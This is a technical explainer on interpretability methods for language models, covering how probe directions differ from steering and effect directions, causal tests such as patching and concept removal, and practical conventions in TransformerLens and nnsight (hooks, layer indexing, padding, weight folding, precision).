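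A useful baseline for any probe is the best simple check of the prompt and the output. The probe adds information only if it catches cases that the check misses, or raises the accuracy of a classifier that already uses the check's result. A probe can have high accuracy across all cases and do neither. A probe that only matches the check can still be worth having if it takes less compute, as the Gemini probes do compared with a language model that reads the whole exchange. For the copied answers, however, comparing two numbers took less compute than running a probe.

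## Detecting a property and causing behaviour

A probe's accuracy shows that a hidden state contains information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output. The direction that best detects a property is often not the right one for changing the model's behaviour.

### Three directions for one property

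The detector is the direction w whose score w·h best separates hidden states h that have the property from those that don't. The signal direction is the direction in which the state moves when the property changes. The effect direction is the direction in which a small step changes the output most. In a nonlinear model, it is the gradient of the output with respect to h, which differs from text to text.

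The signal, detector and effect directions can all differ in the earlier example with correlated noise, where the signal direction was (1, 0) and the best detector was (1, −0.8). Suppose the later layers compute the output y = 0.8h₁ + h₂ from this state, so the effect direction is (0.8, 1). Adding the signal direction raises y by 0.8. Adding the detector changes y by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a researcher who steered with it would wrongly conclude that the property has no influence on the output. Adding (0, 1) raises y by 1, although the second entry has the same distribution in both classes, so a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction carries the property.

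### Recovering the signal from a detector

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. The classifier can give a large weight to a channel that records only the heartbeat, because subtracting that channel removes noise from another one.

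Their remedy is to turn the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which describes how the data change with the classifier's score. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this method to find which brain areas contributed to its classifiers' decisions, and gives the formula for several scores at once. For a single score it reduces to

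a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Each entry of a is the slope of the line that best predicts that entry of h from the score.

In the example with correlated noise, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so

Σ(1, −0.8) = (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0).

The variance of the score is also 0.36, and dividing by it gives (1, 0), the signal direction. This calculation uses the covariance within each class. The full covariance, which includes the difference between the classes, gives (0.61, 0) and a variance of 0.61, so the result is again (1, 0).

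For a probe fitted as w = Σ⁻¹δ, multiplying by Σ returns δ, the difference of class means, which anyone with the labelled data can calculate directly. The conversion is more useful for a detector that comes without its training data, because estimating Σ requires only unlabelled hidden states.

The activation pattern is still a correlation. If toxic texts also tend to be long, the pattern will include the direction for length, and steering along the pattern would change both toxicity and length.

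### Reading and intervening under a causal inner product

In 2023 Park and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a direction for intervening from a direction for reading. They start at the last layer, where the difference between the unembedding rows for "queen" and "king" reads the log-odds of "queen" over "king". An intervention on gender should change these log-odds without changing, say, whether the model answers in English or French.

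Suppose the reading direction for gender is r₁ = (1, 0) and the one for language is r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r₁ to the hidden state raises the gender score by 1 but also raises the language score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The step has to tilt away from r₁ because the reading directions overlap, just as overlapping storage directions forced the reading direction to tilt in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy".

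Park and colleagues obtain the tilt from what they call a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product x·y with x·(My), where M is a matrix. Under this product, the reading directions of any two concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so r₁·(Mr₂) = 0, and Mr₁ = (1, −0.75) is the step that changes only gender. They estimate M as the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding rows over the whole vocabulary. In LLaMA-2, adding directions calculated this way mostly changed the intended concept and left others unchanged.

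In an ideal case, this method and the one from neuroscience agree. If the hidden state is z₁(1, −0.75) + z₂(0, 1.25), where z₁ and z₂ are independent strengths of gender and language with variance 1, its covariance matrix is M, so multiplying r₁ by either matrix gives the same step. But if z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.5 in the texts used, multiplying r₁ by the hidden states' covariance gives (1, −0.125), which raises the language score by 0.5. The causal inner product avoids this error if the covariance of the unembedding rows reflects concepts that vary independently across the vocabulary. This assumption about words has no obvious counterpart for a property such as deception. The calculation also applies only at the last layer, because a step taken earlier still passes through the later layers.

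### Attribution against patching in reward models

Direct attribution splits a reward into the amount each component adds along the reward head. Nadaf tested whether these amounts show which components matter by comparing them with the results of activation patching. For each prompt, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected answer, and measured how much the reward changed. Nadaf repeated this for all 64 components (32 attention layers and 32 MLPs) and compared their ranking by patching effect with their ranking by attribution.

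The table gives the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the components are in the same order under both, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. Nadaf suggests that redundant parallel paths compensate when a patch changes a late MLP.

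Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, so no other component can respond to the change. If the patch replaced the last MLP's output at A's final token with its output at B's final token, w·h would fall by exactly w·(m_A − m_B), which is the component's attribution for the pair.

A more likely explanation is that the two methods use different positions. Attribution counts only what a component adds at the final token, where the reward head reads the state. The patch replaces the component's output at every position from the first token up to the length of the shorter text. If B is shorter than A, the patch never reaches A's final token. Patching the last MLP then has no effect on the reward, because no later attention layer can carry the changes to the final token. If B is longer, A's final token receives an activation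 from partway through B.

For early components the mismatch is reversed. A patch to the first MLP changes every shared position at once, and all later layers use the result, while attribution still counts only the final token. The effect of 30.31 is also almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The patch therefore probably did more than make A resemble B. It combined the embeddings of A's tokens with MLP outputs for B's tokens, a state that neither text would produce.

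The sample is also very small, with one pair of answers per property and model. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution. The correlation of −0.445 has a p-value of 0.0002, but this was calculated as if the 64 components were independent observations and doesn't account for differences between pairs. For correctness in ArmoRM, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was only +0.125, so a few extreme components can change the result.

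Still, a small attribution at the final token doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because it leaves out everything the component does through later layers. This follows from the definitions, and the six pairs illustrate it. The pairs don't show how well attribution predicts the effect of changing the same component at the same position. To measure that, a researcher could patch only the final token, using the activation from B's final token, over many pairs. Attribution and the patching effect should agree at the last MLP, apart from normalisation. Any disagreement at earlier layers would show how much of a component's effect passes through the layers after it.

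### Steering next to the output

Steering next to the reward head would give an almost straight line for any direction, even a random one. Skywork's straight steering curve for agreement is therefore weaker evidence than Nadaf claims for the model representing the concept as a linear direction.

The paper doesn't specify which layer was used for these curves. The library uses the last layer by default, and the nearly constant ratio of slope to cosine, about 2.9, also suggests that layer was used.

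At an earlier layer, a small step αv changes the final score along w by about α(Jᵀw)·v, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. The ratio would usually vary between concepts, because the later layers respond differently to different directions. Measuring the curves again at a middle layer would therefore test something that doesn't already follow from the cosines.

Steering at the last layer also bypasses the computation that evaluates an answer. Adding the agreement vector raised Skywork's reward, but in two test pairs Skywork gave lower rewards to answers that flattered the user by agreeing with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. The steering experiment can't confirm this because it shows how the reward head weights the vector, but not when the earlier layers would produce it.

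### Swapping concepts with Jacobian-lens vectors

The Jacobian lens uses an average of Jᵀw as its direction for each token, so its vectors should work better for interventions at middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it. In one trial, Claude was about to answer "Soccer", but when they swapped the strengths of the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at all token positions, it answered "Rugby".

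The swap finds the coefficients of the two lens vectors in the hidden state, then exchanges them. For example, let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The first two entries of h are 3 times the first vector plus 1 times the second. Exchanging the coefficients gives 1 times the first plus 3 times the second, so the new state is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry doesn't change because both vectors are zero there.

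Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap for fourteen categories, using only targets outside Claude's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the target moved into the top five.

They then tried the same swap with concept vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, they took the hidden state just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which consists of combinations of a few lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swaps along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the remainder.

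All these changes were the same size, so a larger change cannot explain why the inside part worked better. But equalising the sizes also favours the inside part, which has 6.5% of the variance and therefore only about a quarter of the vector's length. The rescaling strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the inside part has more effect for its length, but not how much it contributes at its natural strength.

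A second experiment partly addresses this. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, added a concept's vector while Claude was processing the user's message, and asked what it had detected. Claude named the concept nearly as often when they added only the inside part as when they added the pure lens vector. It rarely named the concept when they added the remainder, even at several times the strength.

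The remainder could still have its small effect by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. To test this, the researchers held the relevant lens coefficients at their original values at every position and layer. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the other experiment.

The lens vectors succeed partly because the lens derives them from effects on output words, which are also what the experiment measures. The split of the concept vectors is more informative because those vectors came from hidden states without reference to the output. A probe might well detect the concept in the 93% that hardly affects the answer. That part could still influence behaviour that these swaps did not measure, such as grammar or style.

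### Removing a property

Another test is to remove a property from the hidden state and see whether the model still works. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021 and applied it to BERT. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the component of every hidden state along the probe's direction, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because deleting dimensions can do damage whatever they contain. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property affected the predictions.

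The procedure needs several rounds because removing the best detector usually leaves some of the property behind. In the example with correlated noise, removing (1, −0.8) leaves the component along (0.8, 1). The class means differ by 0.8 along that direction and the standard deviation is 1.71, so a new probe is still about 59% accurate, from Φ(0.8/3.42). Removing the signal direction (1, 0) instead leaves only the second entry, which has the same distribution in both classes, so accuracy falls to 50% in one step.

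An informal comparison on Llama-2-7b-chat found the same pattern in real hidden states. The property was utility, meaning which of two situations is more pleasant, such as forgetting a mask when visiting a nursing home or a pet store. The researchers fitted directions to about half of 13,700 labelled pairs and compared the directions on classification, steering and removal.

Logistic regression classified best, with about 83% accuracy. The difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate", which uses no training data, reached about 78%. Random directions reached about 60% after the researchers oriented them towards higher utility. To test steering, the researchers added or subtracted each direction while the model continued 500 short texts, and used a separate classifier to determine which continuation was more positive. Most directions worked, but the one from logistic regression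 did significantly worse than the others in later layers.

To test removal, they deleted each direction and trained a new classifier on the other half of the training data. Deleting the difference of class means worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. Deleting the main direction of variation among the differences between paired sentences also worked. Deleting the logistic-regression direction or "Love" minus "Hate" made no detectable difference. The new classifier needed separate data because one trained on the half used to find the directions fell to chance, which made the removal look more complete than it was.

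Noise cancelling explains the results better than spurious correlations, which the researchers suspected logistic regression had picked up. It improves classification while turning the direction away from the signal, and it fits the low cosine between the logistic-regression direction and all the others. A feature that merely accompanies utility in the dataset would also shift the class means, so spurious correlations should harm the difference of means too.

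The removal test measured what a linear classifier could still recover. Its results can disagree with those of amnesic probing, which measures what the model can still do after the removal. A later MLP may use information that remains in a nonlinear form, and attention can bring the property back from positions or layers where it was not removed.

### Tracing what produces a probe's score

Researchers can also treat the probe's score as an output and trace which parts of the model produce it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* using transcoders, which approximate each MLP's output as a sum of a few interpretable features. This gives an attribution graph, which shows which features raised a given number and through which paths. They built one graph for the probe's score and another for the model's next token, then removed features that appeared in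 only one graph and features that appeared in both.

The table gives the probe's score after each removal and, in brackets, how often the model's next token changed.

| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 41.87 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.28 (0%) | 29.84 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
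| Only in the token's graph | 101.82 (100%) | 41.84 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.50 (38%) | 2.93 (67%) | 0.67 (78%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity in Gemma, the features found only in the probe's graph account for more than half the score, and removing them never changed the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing" and "saying" use separate circuits. Some of this separation comes from the selection, because each set contains only features that appear in one of the two graphs. The shared features also weaken the conclusion, since removing them for truthfulness in Gemma almost eliminated the score and changed the token in 67% of cases. In Llama, removing the probe-only features had no measurable effect on the truthfulness score.

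A change in the next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. If a prompt contains a harassment report that quotes an insult, the next word may be the same whether or not the model has detected the insult, but detecting it could change what the model writes several sentences later.

The graphs are more convincing as a description of what the probes read. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one active on words that belittle someone's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. One feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts but in none of the graphs for prompts that needed only memory. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the reasoning probe may partly detect how the questions are phrased. A sentiment feature present in 87 of 100 cases was about equally active on positive and negative texts. Such findings can expose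 a misleading label before anyone collects a second dataset. But they depend on how well the transcoder reproduces the MLPs. Palit and colleagues had also altered the probe directions to make them nearly orthogonal, so the graphs don't exactly describe the probes as first fitted.

### Interventions that push states off their normal range

Any intervention may produce a hidden state unlike those the model produces by itself. The output then shows how the model responds to an unnatural state, which may not be how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also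 measured such shifts for three common methods, including adding a difference of means. In each case, the changed states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from each other.

Some shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, the layer's result stays the same. Others can produce the expected output for the wrong reason, as Grant and colleagues show with a small network. It has three units, and each passes on its value if positive and returns zero otherwise:

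u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network assigns a state to class A if the sum of the three results is positive. Class A contains the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The difference of class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and steering by adding it moves both B states into class A. But the first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. No natural state in either class activates that unit, so the successful steering doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

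Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears when they move the changed state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural part caused it. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. Keeping states within the range spanned by natural ones therefore doesn't guarantee natural behaviour, because an average of natural states may be unnatural.

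Whether a shift is harmless can also depend on the context. In an extended version of the network, the changed state still gives class A in some contexts, but in others it gives a third class, C, which those contexts would not produce without the intervention. Nobody can check every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the changed states lie from natural ones.

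Nadaf's library offers an automatic check based on this work. It fits a normal distribution to a component's natural activations and flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds 2. This distance is scaled by the natural variation in each direction. In 4,096 dimensions, natural activations typically lie about √4096, or 64, from the mean, so a threshold of 2, which would make sense for a single number, would flag nearly everything. The check then counts a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original reward gap, so components with large genuine effects would count as harmful too. A better threshold would come from the distances of natural activations held out from the fit.

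Researchers can also try to keep the changed states closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this for a method that learns which directions to swap, adding a penalty when a changed state moved away from the average natural state with the intended values. In an artificial task, the distance between the changed and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the swaps still worked more than 99% of the time. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shifts only reduce the risk of activating an unused pathway, and that they have no general method for deciding which shifts are harmful. The harm depends on the claim being made, since a shift that activates an unused unit matters little to someone who only wants to steer the model but can invalidate an explanation of how the model normally reaches its answer.

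## What TransformerLens, nnsight and similar libraries do

Reading a hidden state h along a direction w takes one dot product, and steering takes one addition. It is often harder to get h out of a running model or put a changed h back in, and libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight handle this. The method supplies w, which can come from labelled examples, the unembedding, a reward head or a transport map. A library can't make w better, but a mismatch between two libraries' conventions can produce the wrong score even when w is good.

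Most developers of open language models publish them on Hugging Face, and researchers run them with that company's Transformers library. Transformers uses PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks that lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any module of a network. The hook receives the module's output each time the module runs, and it can copy the output or return a different vector in its place. Hooks are enough to read any hidden state, but the modules have different names in different models. The sixth layer is `transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[5]` in Llama, so code written for one doesn't run on the other.

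### Hooks and caches in TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he found few open tools for examining a model's internals. The library gives standard names to the places in a model where a researcher can attach a function, called a hook. For example, `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the sixth layer, and `blocks.5.hook_out` is the stream as it leaves. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes each place as a module that passes its input through unchanged until someone attaches a hook to it.

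The following code reads GPT-2 small's hidden state after the sixth layer, first with a linear probe and then with the logit lens. The values of w and b must come from a probe fitted at the same layer.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
text = "Lyon is a city in"
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text, prepend_bos=False)
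h = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]              # texts, positions, entries

score = h[0, -1] @ w + b                    # linear probe
lens = bridge.unembed(bridge.ln_final(h))   # logit lens
print(bridge.to_string(lens[0, -1].topk(5).indices))
```

The function `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its logits and a cache of activations, indexed by hook name. The index 0 selects the first text and −1 selects its last token. The probe then only has to take the dot product of that state with its direction. The logit lens passes the state through the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and the last line prints the five highest-scoring tokens. As a check on the lens code, applying it to `blocks.11.hook_out`, the state after GPT-2's last layer, should reproduce `logits` apart from rounding.

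Caching everything can take a lot of memory. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the hidden states after all 32 layers of Llama-2-7b take about half a gigabyte in 32-bit numbers, and the attention weights of its 1,024 heads take about four gigabytes. The `names_filter` option restricts the cache to chosen activations, and `stop_at_layer` ends the run early, which saves time when a probe reads a middle layer.

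To change a state, the researcher writes a function that returns the new value:

```python
def steer(h, hook):
    return h + alpha * v

steered = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    text, prepend_bos=False, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", steer)])
```

For activation patching, the function instead returns a hidden state cached from another text. Changing `h[:, -1]` patches only the final token, while returning the whole cached state patches every position. In Nadaf's comparison of attribution with patching, much of the disagreement between the two methods probably came from this choice of positions.

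Hooks passed to `run_with_hooks` last only for that run. Hooks added with `add_hook` stay until the researcher removes them, so a forgotten steering hook changes every later reading in the same session.

### From rewritten models to wrapped ones

Before version 3, TransformerLens's main class, HookedTransformer, loaded a model's weights into the library's own implementation instead of running the model's published code. Someone had to fit each new architecture into this implementation, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce errors, as Larson explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026). The library was therefore slow to support new models.

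Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, the class in the code above. It wraps the Hugging Face model in an adapter that maps the model's module names to the standard ones. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families, and the bridge started with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. HookedTransformer still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

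Some supported models have been tested more than others. The function `check_model_support` reports separately whether the library supports a model and whether anyone has verified that it works. Some architectures also lack certain hooks. For example, attention in DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models compresses some of its inputs, and the bridge doesn't offer the usual separate hooks for those inputs.

TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent in places. According to the migration guide, the options for splitting a model over several processors and for setting its maximum text length have been removed, but both appear in the current reference page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. The guide also states that older hook names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` work on any bridge, but according to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`.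 This second inconsistency doesn't affect code that uses the new names.

Another inconsistency could lead to a wrong result without any error message. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention (hₖ₋₁ + aₖ) and once as the output of attention (aₖ). Splitting a score over the components requires aₖ. For GPT-2, a researcher can check which one the hook returns by adding the values at `blocks.5.hook_in`, `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` and `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out`. If the sum equals `blocks.5.hook_out`, the attention hook returns aₖ.

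### Tracing the original model with nnsight

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced nnsight in 2024, together with a remote service called NDIF (National Deep Inference Fabric). Like the TransformerLens bridge, nnsight runs the original model, but it keeps the module names from the model's own source code. For GPT-2, the same two readings look like this:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

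model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2", device_map="cpu")
with model.trace(text):
    h = model.transformer.h[5].output[0].save()
    lens = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h)).save()

score = h[0, -1] @ w + b
print(model.tokenizer.decode(lens[0, -1].topk(5).indices))
```

nnsight defers the lines inside the `with` block because the hidden state doesn't exist until the model has computed it. It starts the model on the text and carries out each step once the module that step depends on has run. Code that reads several layers should request them in the order the model runs them. `save()` keeps a value for use after the block ends. Assigning a new value to a module's output inside the block changes what the later layers receive, so steering and patching don't need a separate hook function.

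Deferred code can also run on another computer. With `model.trace(text, remote=True)`, NDIF runs the block on its own copy of the model and sends back the saved values. The researcher needs an access key, and NDIF has to be hosting the model. This is useful for large models, since 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Calculating `h[0, -1] @ w + b` inside the block lets NDIF send back one number instead of every hidden state.

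A drawback of keeping the original names is that they depend on the model and sometimes on the installed version of Transformers. In some versions, a layer returns a tuple whose first item contains the hidden states. In others, it returns the hidden states directly, so `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch. Printing the shape of `h` shows which case applies. The code above needs `h` to have three dimensions (texts, positions and entries).

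Clément Dumas's nnterp, a smaller library released in 2025, adds standard names for model components to nnsight. In nnterp, the output of the sixth layer is `model.layers_output[5]` for every supported model, and `model.project_on_vocab` applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. The TransformerLens bridge has a similar design, in that the original model does the computing and the library standardises the names. For a simple reading along a direction, the choice between the two depends mostly on whether the researcher prefers hooks or tracing, and whether the model is large enough to need NDIF.

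### Layers, start tokens and padding

Python indices start at zero, but layers in the formulas for the residual stream are numbered from one, and h₀ is the embedding. The table shows where to find two of GPT-2 small's hidden states in each library.

| Library | After the sixth layer | After the twelfth and last layer |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.11.hook_out` |
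| TransformerLens, older names | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |
| nnsight | `transformer.h[5].output` | `transformer.h[11].output` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | `layers_output[11]` |
| Transformers, list of hidden states | `hidden_states[6]` | not in the list |

The Transformers list has 13 items for GPT-2 because it begins with the embedding. Its last item is the state after the final normalisation, so the unnormalised state after layer 12 is missing. Nadaf's reward-lens also counts from zero and gives the embedding the number −1. The "layer 15" state in a paper can therefore be either of two neighbouring states. Using the wrong one produces no error, and the scores may still look plausible because each layer usually changes the state only a little.

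Token positions can shift too, because the libraries handle start tokens differently. Many models expect a special token at the start of every text. The bridge in TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when they have nothing to copy. nnsight leaves this to the model's tokenizer, and GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a start token. The TransformerLens code above includes `prepend_bos=False` because otherwise the two libraries would give the model different inputs and return different hidden states.

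A start token also shifts every other token one position later, so a reading meant for the fifth token falls on the fourth unless the researcher counts from the end. Positions are also off by one if the researcher tokenizes part of a prompt to find a word's position and forgets to turn off the start token. The start-token setting has no effect in the bridge's `generate` function, so positions in generated text may not match those from `run_with_cache`.

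Some tokenizers, such as OLMo's, add a token that marks the end of a text, and the bridge's `to_tokens` function removes it. If a probe was fitted to the last position using a library that keeps this token, it would read the last ordinary token instead when used with the bridge.

Padding causes a similar problem when a researcher processes several texts at once. All texts in a batch need the same number of positions, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the first text has four tokens and the second has six, padding on the right leaves the first text's last real token at index 3, and `h[0, -1]` reads a padding token. With padding on the left, index −1 is the last real token in both texts, but index 0 of the first text is padding. The bridge uses the tokenizer's default side unless the researcher chooses one. When a probe uses an average over a text, the researcher also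 has to exclude the padding.

The attention mask marks the real tokens, so code can use it to find their positions whether the padding is on the left or the right. A researcher can check the code by scoring a short text alone and then in a batch with a longer one. The two scores should match apart from rounding.

### Folding the normalisation gain

The learned scale in the final normalisation is called the gain. The unembedding multiplies the result straight away, so one can move the gain into the unembedding without changing the output. If x is the normalised state before the gain, g is the gain and u is a token's row in the unembedding, then

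u·(g ⊙ x) = (g ⊙ u)·x,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. TransformerLens calls this step folding. It also folds the gains inside the network into the attention and MLP weights that follow them. If the normalisation also adds a learned shift c, the amount u·c becomes part of the constant b. *further comments*, a technical note from the TransformerLens project, argues that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the following weights as separate objects.

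The normalised state and the row that reads it have to change together, though. Suppose the state is x = (0.6, 0.8), scaled to length one to keep the numbers simple, the normalisation's gain is g = (2, 1), and the row is u = (1, 1). Before folding, the normalisation returns (1.2, 0.8) and the score is 2.0. After folding, it returns (0.6, 0.8) and the row becomes (2, 1), so the score is still 2.0. But the new state with the old row gives 1.4, and the old state with the new row gives 3.2.

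Such a mixture can easily arise because the defaults differ. HookedTransformer folds the gain when it loads a model. The bridge keeps the original weights until the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which changes them in place. Unembedding rows copied before the call no longer match normalised states recorded after it. Restoring the original weights requires reloading the model. TransformerLens also advises against calling the function twice, which can easily happen when someone reruns a notebook cell.

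Folding by itself doesn't change the residual stream, since it alters only the weights that read from the stream. A probe on the hidden state after layer k therefore gives the same score. Folding does matter for directions taken from the unembedding or a reward head, and for probes fitted to normalised states.

TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens and for attribution, because the original weights would give wrong attributions. This happens when someone multiplies a normalised state by the original unembedding without applying the gain. The code above avoids the problem because `ln_final` still applies the gain. For attribution with the original weights, a researcher can calculate g ⊙ u by hand. The bridge's `tokens_to_residual_directions` function returns the unembedding vectors of chosen tokens, but its documentation warns that these are misleading without folding.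 TransformerLens stores each token's vector as a column of the unembedding, whereas Transformers stores it as a row.

The last item in the Transformers list is already normalised, so a logit lens that normalises every item applies the gain to it twice, which can change how tokens rank. In the example, the first normalisation returns (1.2, 0.8). The second scales this to length one, giving (0.83, 0.55), and applies the gain again, giving (1.66, 0.55). Suppose one token has the row (1, 0) and another has (0, 1.6). With the correct state, they score 1.2 and 1.28, so the second token ranks first. After the extra normalisation, they score 1.66 and 0.89, so the order reverses. A plot of the logit lens over the whole list would show a sudden change at the last layer caused by the extra normalisation.

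### Centring the residual stream

Standard layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and other models use, first subtracts the average of a state's entries, so that average doesn't affect their predictions. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens removes the average by centring the embeddings and all the weights that write to the stream. The model's predictions stay the same, but its hidden states change. For example, the state (3, 1) has an average of 2 and becomes (1, −1), so the score of a probe along (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1. With a threshold of 2, the probe would now classify the state differently.

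A direction fitted to centred states still works on the original ones after a small correction. Write h̄ for the average entry of h, w̄ for the average entry of w, and **1** for the vector whose entries are all 1. Then

w·(h − h̄**1**) = (w − w̄**1**)·h.

Subtracting the average of w's entries from each entry corrects this. It turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which gives the original state (3, 1) a score of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the same as before.

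The reverse isn't always possible. A direction fitted to the original states gives the same scores on centred states only if its entries average zero. Otherwise, part of each score came from the average of the state's entries, which centring removes. That part differs from text to text, so changing b can't restore it, and the researcher has to refit the probe on centred states or go back to the original weights. Steering GPT-2 doesn't have this problem. Adding (1, 0) has the same effect on the model's output as adding (0.5, −0.5), because every later normalisation removes the difference.

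Many recent models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, the variant that doesn't subtract the average, so centring the stream would change their predictions. For example, RMSNorm divides (3, 1) by √5 and returns (1.34, 0.45), but centring (3, 1) first gives (1, −1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has two options that the researcher has to switch off when folding RMSNorm, one that folds a learned shift, which RMSNorm doesn't have, and one that centres the weights after the normalisation.

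The listed defaults for compatibility mode include centring, with no exception for RMSNorm models. A researcher can check whether a particular model was centred by testing whether the entries of a hidden state average zero after the call. The model's next-token probabilities should be the same before and after the call, but comparing logits would be misleading because the mode also centres the unembedding, which shifts all the logits by the same amount.

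Centring the unembedding means subtracting the average row from every row, which can change the direction for a single token. In the earlier example, the rows for "yes", "no" and "maybe" were (1, 1), (−1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (1, 1), so the centred rows are (0, 0), (−2, 1) and (2, −1). After centring, no component contributes anything to "yes", but the direction for "yes" minus "no" is still (2, −1).

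Compatibility mode also changes how much of a layer's output is credited to each attention head. A head may add a constant, called a value bias, to every vector it averages. Because the head's attention weights sum to one, the bias adds the same amount to its output on every text. TransformerLens moves the biases of all the heads in a layer into one constant for the layer, which leaves the layer's total output unchanged.

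### Numerical precision

Even when two libraries use the same weights and conventions, their hidden states may differ slightly because of rounding. The bridge loads models in 32-bit precision by default. Researchers often run larger models in 16-bit precision to save memory, and Nadaf used the 16-bit format bfloat16. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so if one entry of the residual stream is 100 and a layer adds 0.2, the stored result is still 100. The gaps between representable numbers grow with their size, so the few very large entries of a hidden state have the coarsest rounding.

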